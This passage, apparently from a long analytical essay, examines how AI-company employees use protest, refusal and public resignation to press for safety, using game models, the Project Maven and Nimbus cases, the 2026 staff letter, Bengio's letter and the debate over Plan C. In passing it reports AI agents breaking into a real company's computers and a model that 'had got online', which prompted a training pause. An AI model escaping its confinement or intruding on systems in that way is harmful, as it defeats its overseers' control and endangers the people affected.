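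The data from September 2026 weaken the argument but don't overturn it. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, and only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But Trippenbach and colleagues never disputed that most people favour regulation when a pollster asks. They doubted that warnings made it a priority, and the best test of that would be to repeat The Argument's question about top issues.

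Coxon's success fits their theory in one respect. They thought people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Coxon could point to AI agents that had broken into a real company's computers a few weeks before, while Hinton and Leike had no such example.

### How much the resignations caused

The table sets out the main changes that came after a resignation, with the reasons for and against crediting it.

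| What happened | Link to a resignation | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism, May 2024 | Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and the story broke on the day of Leike's thread | Leaked documents and anger among staff |
| OpenAI set up its safety committee, May 2024 | It came eleven days after Leike's thread | The next major model was in training |
| Senators questioned OpenAI, July 2024 | Their questions repeated the leavers' complaints | Few |
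| Amodei called for a joint slowdown, September 2026 | Coxon had proposed this four days earlier | The July letter and Pachocki's appeal |
| Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, September 2026 | Sanders announced it in reply to Coxon | Sanders was already preparing legislation |
| OpenAI paused training, September 2026 | None | A model had got online |

Congress did almost nothing when Sharma resigned, seven months before Coxon did, so a resignation by itself was not enough to produce a large political response. The summer's break-ins and the July letter were not enough on their own either, since they drew a much smaller response than the one in September. The September response probably took a frightening event, a public that already disliked the industry and a person willing to resign over it. With only one such case, nobody can say how often that combination would work, or whether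 another incident in the autumn would have had the same effect without Coxon.

The easiest results to trace followed specific complaints, such as Kokotajlo's about a contract clause and Leike's about computing power. Coxon's accusation that two companies were gambling with everyone's lives reached far more people, but an executive could agree with most of it without changing anything.

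## Protest without leaving and the threat to quit

An employee who objects to a company's plans can protest and threaten to resign if nothing changes. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit gave voice much of its force. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) used a game between a citizen and a government to work out when this is true. The same game fits an employee and a company.

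### A game of protest and departure

The game begins after the company has done something the employee dislikes, such as cutting the time for safety tests. The change is worth 1 to the company, and reversing it would be worth 1 to the employee. The employee can leave, stay and accept the change, or protest, which lowers the employee's payoff by c. The company responds to a protest by either reversing the change or ignoring the protest. If it ignores the protest, the employee then decides whether to leave or stay.

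E is what leaving is worth to the employee, where staying and accepting the change is worth 0. L is what the company gains by keeping the employee.

| How the game ends | Employee gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| The employee leaves at once | E | 1 |
| The employee stays and accepts the change | 0 | 1 + L |
| The employee protests and the company gives way | 1 − c | L |
| The employee protests in vain and leaves | E − c | 1 |
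| The employee protests in vain and stays | −c | 1 + L |

Clark, Golder and Golder use "loyalty" for staying and accepting the change. They mean only that the person has no better option, whereas Hirschman meant an attachment to the organization.

The game can be solved by working backward from the last decision. Protesting lowers the employee's payoff by the same amount whether they then stay or leave, so after a failed protest they leave only if E is above 0. If E is 0 or less, the company knows the employee will stay, so it ignores the protest and keeps both the change and the employee. If E is above 0, ignoring the protest means losing the employee, so the company compares the 1 it gets from the change with the L it gets from the employee. It therefore gives way only if E is above 0 and L is above 1.

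Suppose E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. The company would get 1.5 by giving way to a protest and 1 by ignoring it, so it gives way. The employee therefore protests and gets 0.8, rather than leaving and getting 0.3. If L is 0.5, the company would ignore a protest, so the employee does better to leave at once and get 0.3 than to protest first and end up with 0.1.

An employee with a very good offer elsewhere may also leave without protesting, even if a protest would have worked. If E is 0.9 in the first example, leaving is worth more than the 0.8 from a successful protest. So an outsider who sees someone leave quietly cannot tell whether the company would have listened. Clark, Golder and Golder make the same point about wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to improve but moved their children instead.

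The most powerful employees may never have to protest. In a longer version of the game, the company first decides whether to make the change. If it values an employee highly and knows the employee could leave, it drops the plan before anyone complains. An AI company may have abandoned many plans because it expected its best researchers to object, and outsiders would have no record of those plans.

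### What a public exit adds

A protest can also embarrass a company, but in the basic game this doesn't affect the company's reply, because the damage is done by then and giving way won't undo it. Real protests can last longer if managers ignore them, so embarrassment probably matters more in practice than in the game.

When an employee protests before resigning, the company can still avoid the damage of a public resignation. Clark, Golder and Golder do not include this damage in their model, but it can be added as d, which covers the harm to the company's reputation and recruitment and the added attention from lawmakers. If the company ignores the protest and the employee leaves and speaks out, the company now gets 1 − d, so it gives way if L is greater than 1 − d. Without d, the company ignored the protest when L was 0.5. If d is 0.6, ignoring the protest brings the company only 0.4, so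 it gives way.

A researcher whose value to the company is too small to win an argument might therefore win it by being ready to go public. The damage d depends on the news as well as on the researcher. After Jacob Coxon's thread passed 100 million views, managers had reason to expect more damage from the next public resignation, even by someone equally junior.

A threat to quit publicly works only if managers believe it. An employee who speaks out may lose future jobs, friends or money, and someone who has already decided to leave might prefer to do so quietly. Managers will take the threat more seriously from a person who is known to care about warning the public. Daniel Kokotajlo showed that he cared when he risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. An employee who is sure to sign a non-disparagement agreement on leaving cannot make the threat credibly.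 OpenAI's old exit papers therefore weakened the voice of people who still worked there, as well as silencing those who had left.

Managers often cannot tell whether an employee would leave. If they put the probability at p, ignoring the protest brings them 1, plus L if the employee stays, minus d if the employee leaves and speaks out. Giving way is better when p × (L + d) is greater than 1. If L is 1.5 and the employee would leave quietly, so that d is 0, managers give way when p is above two-thirds. If L is 0.5 and d is 0.6, they give way only when p is above about 91%.

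Clark, Golder and Golder show that an employee who can't afford to leave can still win by protesting alongside others who would, as long as managers can't tell them apart. They advise such employees not to do anything that would reveal that they can't leave.

### How unvested shares weaken a protest

Unvested shares lower E. Suppose leaving would be worth 0.3 to a researcher with no shares at stake, but this researcher would lose unvested shares worth 0.5. E is then −0.2, so the researcher would stay after a failed protest. The company knows this because it wrote the vesting schedule, so it can ignore the protest and keep both the change and the researcher, even if L is 1.5. The shares weaken the researcher's voice even if the researcher has never thought of resigning.

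Other things lower E too. A foreign researcher whose right to live in the United States depends on the job may have only about two months to find another sponsor. An employee who joined because of the company's mission may think no other job matters as much. Safety researchers who believe their work makes a catastrophe less likely have a strong reason to stay, and managers who know this can ignore them.

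Leaving doesn't protect a researcher from a catastrophe, so E, the value of leaving, must come from other things, such as a clear conscience, a better job or the freedom to speak. A job offer from a rival raises E, as did OpenAI's decision to end its vesting cliff for new staff.

The game also assumes that the company wants to keep the employee. Managers who care only about launch dates may see a researcher who keeps asking for more tests as a nuisance, and L could then be negative. If L is −0.2, the company gives way only if the damage from a public resignation would exceed 1.2. Safety staff at careless companies are therefore the least able to put pressure on managers by threatening to stop working for them, and depend most on the damage they could do by speaking out.

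### Google and Project Maven

Employees who protest together can have a higher combined L than any of them has alone. Ten researchers who are each worth 0.15 to a company are worth 1.5 as a group, so the company should give in if it believes all ten would quit. But if the company gives in, each of them benefits whether or not they joined the protest, so each has a reason to let the others take the risk.

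The best-known success is a 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 3,000 people signed the letter, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), and about a dozen employees resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

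The protest probably succeeded partly because the contract was small for Google. It was reportedly worth about $9 million, though executives had hoped it would lead to much more. Google was also competing hard for the few people who understood modern AI, and a dozen resignations made it easier to believe others would follow. The resignations and the letter came together, so no one can say how much either would have achieved alone.

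The victory was limited, because Google kept working with the military in other areas and the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. By then many of the people who had won the promise had left, and the company had more to gain from military work.

A larger share of AI researchers say they would resign over weapons work, or threaten to, than resigned from Google over Project Maven. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. About one in 250 of those who signed the Maven letter resigned. The comparison is rough, because Project Maven analysed video and did not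 build such weapons, and because threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. Only 17% of the researchers contacted answered the survey, and those who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply.

The survey also found that researchers' objections depended on the task. Some 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed military work on logistics. An organiser who wants colleagues to act together will therefore do better to target a narrow, widely disliked project than to complain about everything the company does.

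Competition also limits what a protest inside one company can achieve. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the letter accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" and asked the two companies' leaders to refuse together. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand signatures.

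The letter was meant to show staff at each company where staff at the other stood. But OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement respected both limits. Staff who threaten to resign from one company can't make a rival turn down the same contract.

### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter about slowing automated AI development, is the largest joint statement so far by staff of rival AI companies. News reports gave different totals because people kept signing. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 two days later, and Revkin's count of 1,386 is the highest.

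Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes Andrew Trask's count of the staff who had signed by the first evening. Trask took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Approximate workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

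Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed the letter, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their company's leadership. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Yet akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, even though the two largest groups of signatories could have signed with their companies' approval. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from the public or from future employers.

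Unlike the Maven protesters, the letter's signers made their request to the United States government and asked nothing of the companies. As Stan noted, they didn't call for anyone to slow down now. Nobody threatened to resign if the government refused. In the terms of the game, the signers had little to lose by signing, and the employers had no demand to meet.

This careful wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Someone could support preparing to slow down without believing that it was time to do so, or that AI was likely to kill everyone. Mowshowitz thought the wording struck the best available balance between saying more and getting more important people to sign. In the same article Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing,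 officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better journeys it might bring.

Both judgements can be right, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The letter could show worried employees how many others shared their view. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. He also hoped that the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

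Staff can organise more easily when they know how many colleagues are worried, and a later protest with specific demands could build on the list. Jacob Coxon's name is on the copy from launch day, so he had first used a form of voice that his employer approved of. Six weeks later he resigned, turning to a form that it did not approve of.

### Openly refusing the work

An employee can also refuse a particular task without resigning. In September 2026, around the time of Coxon's resignation, an online post urged AI company staff to do this openly and let the company dismiss them if it wanted to. Refusing makes managers choose between dropping the task and punishing an employee for a moral objection, whereas resigning makes room for a successor who may have fewer scruples.

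The post argued that punishing the employee would hurt the company. Journalists would report that the company had fired someone for refusing to do something harmful, which is a stronger story than a resignation. Colleagues would trust their managers less, particularly at companies that recruit people by promising to take safety seriously. The refusal would also be a costly signal, because the employee risks losing salary and shares every day it continues, and future employers may avoid someone who might refuse again.

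The main objection was that the company wouldn't have to dismiss anyone for protesting. AI companies are rich enough to give the employee a comfortable job with no influence, wait for a mistake and then dismiss them for that. Outsiders would then think the employee had been dismissed for poor performance, and the employee would have lost the chance to leave at a good moment.

With L at 0.5 and d at 0.6 in the game, the company gets 0.5 if it gives way and 0.4 if it dismisses an employee who then tells the newspapers. If it moves the employee aside and gives the task to a colleague, it keeps the policy's full value of 1, minus what it pays someone to do little. That option is best unless the idle employee and the example they set reduce its payoff by more than 0.5.

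An employee who would resign publicly after being sidelined can still put pressure on the company. But if the damage they could do falls below 0.5 after several months without useful information or colleagues' attention, the company can ignore them again. Refusal is therefore most likely to work when few people can do the task, when colleagues would also refuse it, or when the employee would leave as soon as managers sidelined them.

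In June 2018, Bloomberg reported that a group of influential Google engineers had refused to build a security feature that the company wanted in order to win sensitive military contracts. Google reportedly postponed the feature, though one person told Bloomberg that the company had only reduced the feature's scope. The engineers had advantages that a lone objector lacks, since they acted together and Google needed their skills.

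Even a lone employee can sometimes set limits on their work. A researcher at OpenAI recalled joining with a commitment not to work on anything that made models more capable, and said this had caused no trouble. But the researcher had an established reputation and a relaxed first manager, and thought the company's culture had been different then. It is also easier to agree on limits before accepting a job than to announce them in the middle of a project, because the company can plan around them.

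Safety researchers may find it hard to identify a task to refuse. Their managers mostly ask for tests, monitoring and research that sound useful, even if the overall effect is to help the company release stronger models sooner. Someone who objects to that effect would have to refuse all work, and a company can dismiss them for not doing their job. An engineer who refuses to help with one training run has a clearer case.

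Outsiders may also find a refusal harder to understand than a resignation, because they can't easily check which tasks an employee has declined or whether the employee still does other work that helps the company. Several people in the discussion therefore preferred resignation. One pointed to the Wall Street Journal's article on Coxon as evidence that a single engineer's departure could still be news. Another replied that such articles take preparation, and that Coxon must have found an interested journalist before he announced his exit. An employee who expects a refusal to become public would need to plan just as carefully, because the company will choose when to dismiss them.

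An organiser who had studied protest movements suggested that employees prepare by asking for the disputed instruction in writing, consulting the company's lawyers, declining anything outside their contracts and keeping a record. They could then refuse openly when someone asks them for a decision. These steps would make it harder for the company to claim later that it had dismissed them for something else. Anyone whose job might be at risk should also talk to an independent lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

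### Evidence from threatened democracies

The organiser based the case for refusal on Pinckney and Trilling's *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025). They studied a random sample of periods in which elected governments weakened democratic institutions. They recorded what opposition campaigns did, and what people inside four "pillars of support" (groups whose cooperation a government needs) did after turning against the government.

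People in the pillars did best when they stopped cooperating. According to the organiser's summary, non-cooperation succeeded in 67% of cases and verbal protest in 33%. Protest of any kind made up 57% of the 293 tactics recorded, so people most often chose the least successful approach. Quiet outreach worked best for campaigners trying to win over a pillar, but the pillar moved towards democracy in only about 39% of those cases. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign.

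The figures are correlations from a fairly small sample. Officials may refuse to cooperate mostly when a government is already weak and likely to lose, which would make non-cooperation look more effective than it is. Campaigners may also choose pressure after quiet persuasion has failed.

Refusal also works differently in a company than in a government. An official may be the only person with the legal authority to certify an election, whereas a manager can usually give an engineer's task to somebody else within a day. Judges and civil servants who refuse can appeal to a constitution or the law, but AI researchers often object to plans that are legal and that their colleagues may not think are wrong. Success is harder to define as well. Officials who protect an election prevent the harm they feared, but a researcher who stops one training run may find that a rival company starts a similar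 one.

One reader of the organiser's post doubted the comparison because dissidents, unlike AI employees, face violence. The organiser answered that most of the officials in the study were not risking prison either. They risked their careers and friendships, much as AI staff do, so this part of the comparison seems fair.

The study gives modest support to the idea that employees should consider withholding their work as well as speaking, and that outsiders who want their help may achieve more by building relationships with them than by shouting at them. It doesn't show that a lone researcher who refuses a task has a two-in-three chance of success, because Pinckney and Trilling studied groups on which a government depended.

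### When the company dismisses the protester

People who protest from inside a company risk dismissal, and they and their employers rarely agree on the reason. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company.

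Aschenbrenner also said he had earlier written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. By his account, when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

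Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the document and the dismissal papers. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it can also enforce a rule only against its critics. Aschenbrenner's account would be stronger if others at OpenAI had shared similar documents without punishment, as he said they had, and OpenAI's would be stronger if it had dismissed people who leaked similar material but had never complained about safety.

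Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 shows how a threat to quit can fail. Gebru co-led an AI ethics team, and managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied that she would agree if the company met certain conditions, such as explaining who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise they could discuss a date for her to leave. Google answered that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately.

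Gebru said that Google had fired her. The company said that the paper ignored relevant research, and it objected to an email in which she had criticised its treatment of minority staff. Either way, its managers had decided they would rather lose her than accept her terms. They seem to have underestimated d, the harm to Google from losing her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Pichai apologised for how the episode had made staff question their place at the company, but Gebru did not get her job back.

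In April 2024, Google staff held sit-ins at two of the company's offices over Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 employees within days and, according to the organisers, about 50 in all. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting work, while the organisers said some had only been nearby.

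The contrast with Project Maven fits the game, because the Nimbus contract was far larger and Google could expect to replace the protesters more easily than the AI specialists of 2018. But the tactics also differed. The Maven staff wrote a letter, while the Nimbus protesters occupied an executive's office, which gave Google a reason to fire them unrelated to their opinions.

Companies can also punish people less visibly. In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that companies usually control which employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts. He said that an employee who used an interview to call for a ban on more capable AI would probably lose permission to give others, and that dismissal would be likely only if they kept doing it against instructions. He considered this ordinary corporate caution, and thought that damaging his influence inside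 the company would do more harm than a public statement would do good.

Nate Soares replied that this silence misleads the public. If safety researchers discuss their work cheerfully and never mention that they would prefer the whole industry to stop, listeners will assume the experts have things under control. Soares thought even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He would rather see researchers leave and explain why than stay on condition that they never mentioned their fears. But not everyone who works on safety wants the industry to stop. The DeepMind researcher asked critics to consider that he might simply disagree with them before concluding that the job had corrupted him.

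Some staff have already spoken more freely than this exchange implied they could. Leo Gao of OpenAI put his name to a comment on the July letter that described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks gave equally blunt warnings after Coxon resigned. All three described a danger that their companies' leaders had also publicly acknowledged, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to an employee who publicly opposed a particular launch.

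## Whether and when to leave

A researcher who plans to resign publicly must decide when. Leaving early gives up influence inside the organization, but waiting may mean speaking only after the important decisions have been made. A simple model helps separate the points on which people disagree. The model does not come from a published source, and all its numbers are invented.

### A model of the choice

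Let *a* be the good a researcher does in a year by staying, after subtracting what a replacement would do. *W* is the good the same person would do in a year of work outside, and *V(t)* is the value of resigning publicly *t* years from now. *T* is the horizon, the time after which it is too late to make much difference, perhaps because somebody has already built superintelligence. A researcher who leaves at time *t* achieves

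*a·t + V(t) + W·(T − t)*

Staying inside for another year adds *a*, gives up a year of outside work worth *W*, and changes *V* by *V′(t)*, the yearly rate at which *V* rises or falls. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as *a − W + V′(t)* is above zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, so value is measured in years of outside work. Let *a* be 3, *T* be three years, and *V* start at 10 and fall by 1 a year. Leaving now gives 10 + 3 = 13. Leaving after two years gives 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, so waiting is better. If managers sideline the researcher and *a* falls to 0.5, waiting two years gives 1 + 8 + 1 = 10, so leaving now is better.

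| When the researcher leaves | Total if *a* is 3 | Total if *a* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 13 | 13 |
| After one year | 14 | 11.5 |
| After two years | 15 | 10 |

The size of *V* doesn't affect the best time to leave. If *V* started at 50 and still fell by 1 a year, every total would rise by 40 and the best time would stay the same. A large *V* is a good reason to resign publicly at some point instead of leaving silently, but it is a reason to hurry only if *V* is falling fast.

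The formula stops working close to the horizon. It gives 16 for leaving after three years, but a warning on the last day would come too late to change anything, so *V* must fall sharply at some point before then. Nobody knows when, which is a reason not to plan on waiting until the end. The model also leaves out the researcher's personal gains and losses, including shares.

### What moves the value of a resignation

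Seniority and knowledge of the company both raise *V* and usually grow with time, so a new employee may gain by waiting. Jacob Coxon, for example, had little to report about how Anthropic worked after four months there. Corroboration from colleagues also raises *V*, but they may not decide whether to give it until the researcher has left.

Other things lower *V* over time. Someone who has helped build five generations of a model will have to explain why they objected only to the sixth, and a researcher who waits until their shares are safe sends a weaker costly signal. A warning can also come too late to affect a decision. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders criticised OpenAI over California's SB 1047 while state lawmakers were still considering the bill, and the same criticism a few months later could not have helped it.

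Repetition should also lower *V*, because newspapers lose interest in a warning they have already printed. But novelty cannot be the most important factor, since Coxon reached far more people than Jan Leike despite speaking out after about ten others had.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributed Coxon's reach to a change in the public mood and thought Coxon had no idea what would follow. If that is right, *V* can rise suddenly for reasons a researcher neither controls nor foresees, and a researcher might do best to stay in quiet times and be ready to leave when an incident makes the public listen. But an incident also makes managers listen, so *a* rises in the same weeks, and the researcher has to guess whether the public's or the managers' attention will last longer.

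Automation may eventually reduce both researchers' leverage and their knowledge of their company's systems. Obsolete argued that AI researchers are close to the peak of their power, since companies can't train better models without them but are paying them to automate that work. If the researchers succeed, they will be the first to lose leverage. A company that no longer needs its researchers would have less reason to fear their leaving, and they would see less of what its systems were doing. On this view, waiting a long time to leave is probably a mistake, even for someone whose influence is growing now.

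### A decision that is hard to reverse

An employee who stays can still resign next year, but a researcher can rarely go back after publicly attacking the company. This makes waiting more attractive when the researcher is unsure how much good staying does. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 3 or 0.5, and the researcher will find out which by working for another year. The average is 1.75, so *a − W + V′* is −0.25, and under the simple rule the researcher leaves now, for a total of 13.

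A researcher who waits a year can learn *a* before deciding whether to leave. If *a* is 3, staying for a second year brings the total to 15. If *a* is 0.5, leaving after the first year brings it to 11.5. The average is 13.25, slightly more than the total from leaving at once.

That small advantage disappears if the researcher keeps finding reasons to stay. In the original example, someone who plans to resign in two years but never does achieves only 9 (3 a year for three years). Waiting then beats leaving now only if the chance of carrying out the plan is above two-thirds. People who think that money and status gradually change an employee's judgement will expect the chance to be lower.

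Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, suggests, as a partial remedy, that people who take alignment jobs at frontier companies publicly state their red lines before they start, so that their friends can hold them to account. A precise line, such as the company training a model after it has failed a named test, would work better than a promise to leave if the company becomes reckless, because an employee can always decide that the company isn't quite reckless yet.

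Staying has irreversible effects too. A researcher who helps make a model more capable cannot undo that work by resigning later, and the company may dismiss a critic before they resign and give its own account of why.

### Bengio's letter

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, published a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he asked them to consider whether they wanted to be part of work that might be pushing humanity towards the brink.

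Bengio said he wasn't judging those who stayed. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public does. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough. He rejected the arguments that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must reach it before its rivals, because he thought none of them was prepared to build it safely.

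In the model's terms, Bengio thinks employees overestimate *a*. As evidence, he said that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue with work he loved. He also quoted Coxon's description in *Time* of colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. People who think this way may never ask how much good their work is doing.

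Bengio also argued that *W* is higher than employees suppose. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. He was therefore recruiting as well as advising, and an employee could reasonably take that into account. But one more researcher would make a difference at a non-profit that has money and too few researchers.

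Bengio's argument depends much less on *V*. Someone who moved silently from OpenAI to LawZero would have done most of what he asked, so he argues more for exit than for public resignation.

### The case for staying

No employee of a frontier company seems to have published a reply to Bengio. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had explained their positions a month before his letter, in response to Coxon, and Marks had said he stayed because he hoped to make the worst outcomes less likely. The fullest argument against the advice to quit came from outside the companies, three weeks after the letter.

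In *Against SURA* (2026), the widely read blogger Scott Alexander argues against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that careful companies must stop even if others race on, and that worried employees should quit whatever their role and however their company compares with its rivals. He supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but is concerned with what happens if nobody can arrange one.

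For that case he describes Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously build a lead over those that don't. Just before reaching superintelligence, they pause together, use the whole lead for safety research with the help of very advanced models, and release a system they hope is aligned just before the others catch up. He admits this is dangerous. The plan depends on good alignment teams inside the leading companies, and people who quit now will not be on them.

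Alexander's argument implies that *a* isn't constant, because most of the good an employee could do comes at the very end. Suppose staying is worth only 1 a year for the first two years. An employee who intends to be there for the final pause gives up *V* altogether, while leaving now would still be worth 13, so the last year would have to be worth more than 11 for staying to be better. That is a lot, but not absurd for someone with a say in how a company spent its last months before superintelligence.

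The final year is worth that much only if the company is still in the lead, its managers really stop, and they listen to the alignment team when they have the most to lose by stopping. In the essay on leaving Anthropic, Benton pointed out another obstacle: companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under competition law.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that Plan C deserved preparation, and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought the world could prepare for both plans without every individual doing so, which leaves room for some people to quit and others to stay. He also expected reasonable versions of stopping and raising the alarm to help even with Plan C, whereas by his summary Alexander believes they harm the chances of a pause as well as Plan C. So the two disagree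 about whether *V* is positive or negative. In a section heading, Mowshowitz wrote that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". The response to Coxon supports him more than the response to Mrinank Sharma does. Even if he is right, that is a reason to resign publicly at some point, and he would need a further argument to show that people should do it now.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander's older essays had urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right. Buterin applied that test to Plan C and argued that racing ahead works equally well for any company that believes it is the responsible one, whether or not it is. He therefore thought Plan C amounted in practice to the openly domineering argument for American supremacy in AI, made in a far more thoughtful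 tone.

This bears on *a* because employees of several companies can each think it good that their own is ahead, and they can't all be right. Some of these apparent gains cancel out across the industry. Buterin's objection is stronger against people who make models more capable than against those who test them, since a careful tester is useful whichever company wins. He said he had only medium confidence in his argument.

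Halberstadt made a more ordinary case for staying. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the one who takes a vacant alignment job may not care about catastrophe. A reader objected that an equally good successor would free the worried researcher to do something else. Halberstadt answered that the successor would be as talented but choose different problems, such as getting the current model ready for release, while a researcher who cares about catastrophe would work on methods that might still hold for much stronger systems.

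The same reader thought that, per person, METR and the advocacy group Encode probably reduced the risk more than most companies' alignment staff did. They are also short of staff, and only people worried about catastrophe are likely to apply. That makes *W* high for the people Bengio was addressing. Halberstadt partly agreed and said the advice was for people whose alternative was a job unrelated to safety. For them *W* is close to zero, so the two positions conflict less than their titles suggest.

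Other critics think that *a* can be negative. A company needs its models to behave well before it can sell them, so alignment research may bring the next release forward. It may also prevent the small, visible failures that could frighten governments into acting. In online debates, some critics add that respected safety researchers make the company look trustworthy to outsiders and new recruits. A famous researcher has more influence inside the company but also lends it more credibility, so fame doesn't settle whether that person should stay.

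After the departures from OpenAI in 2024, a participant in one such debate said the world should obviously want more safety-conscious people there, not fewer. Another replied that the people who left had surely considered this and gone anyway, which was alarming in itself. Their departure is some evidence that *a* was low at OpenAI, though an exhausted person may leave a job in which they were still doing good.

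### Leaving together

Halberstadt expected resignations to carry more weight with the employer and the public if employees coordinated them. A company can replace one person more easily than a whole team, and people who leave together corroborate one another immediately. But they need to agree on what to say. Ilya Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week, but Sutskever praised the company while Leike accused it of putting products first. A joint statement from its chief scientist and the head of its alignment work would have been much harder to dismiss.

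Leaving together also removes more inside influence at once. In one online debate, someone who opposed urging researchers to quit predicted that if only some of the worried researchers left, AI development would slow by 1% and the field would lose 10% of its awareness of the danger. The figures were illustrative, but departures could well reduce awareness proportionally more than they slow development if most of the concern comes from a small minority of staff.

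Researchers could also stay until enough colleagues are ready to act. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an undated online exchange from after Hinton left Google, a post urged staff to quit at once. One person answered that AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, but that humanity would probably still do better if worried researchers stayed so that many of them could later press for a pause together. The reply was that the time for a pause had already come, and that researchers should strike until their companies moved people from capability research to alignment. The person who had advised staying thought a strike then would just get them fired, but that one in a year or two might achieve something.

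Someone who stays for this reason is betting that *V* will rise. That can happen only if somebody organises the others, because each employee would prefer not to go first. Employees could each promise to resign if a set number of colleagues did the same, so that nobody risked leaving alone. A union could also let them act together without giving up their access. Obsolete reported that Google DeepMind's British staff had voted to form one, the first at a frontier company.

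Departures can reinforce one another without any plan. Benton had meant to explain the move to METR at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to publish the essay that week. Two former employees thus gave overlapping public accounts of the same company within three days.

Some people advise researchers to plan their departure with a journalist. Zoë Hitzig's essay appeared in the New York Times two days after she resigned, so she probably arranged it beforehand. A journalist can look for corroboration before the company gives its side, and can ask the questions that a social media thread leaves unanswered. But the researcher risks dismissal if the company finds out about the plan, and must still keep its secrets. The largest response so far went to a thread whose author, if Lambert is right, did not expect it, so researchers can also reach the public without careful planning.

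### Hinton, Leike and Coxon

Every figure in the next table is a guess, based mostly on what the three men and their colleagues said. The last column shows whether another year inside would have increased or reduced what each man achieved.

| | *a* | *W* | *V′* | *a − W + V′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −2.5 |
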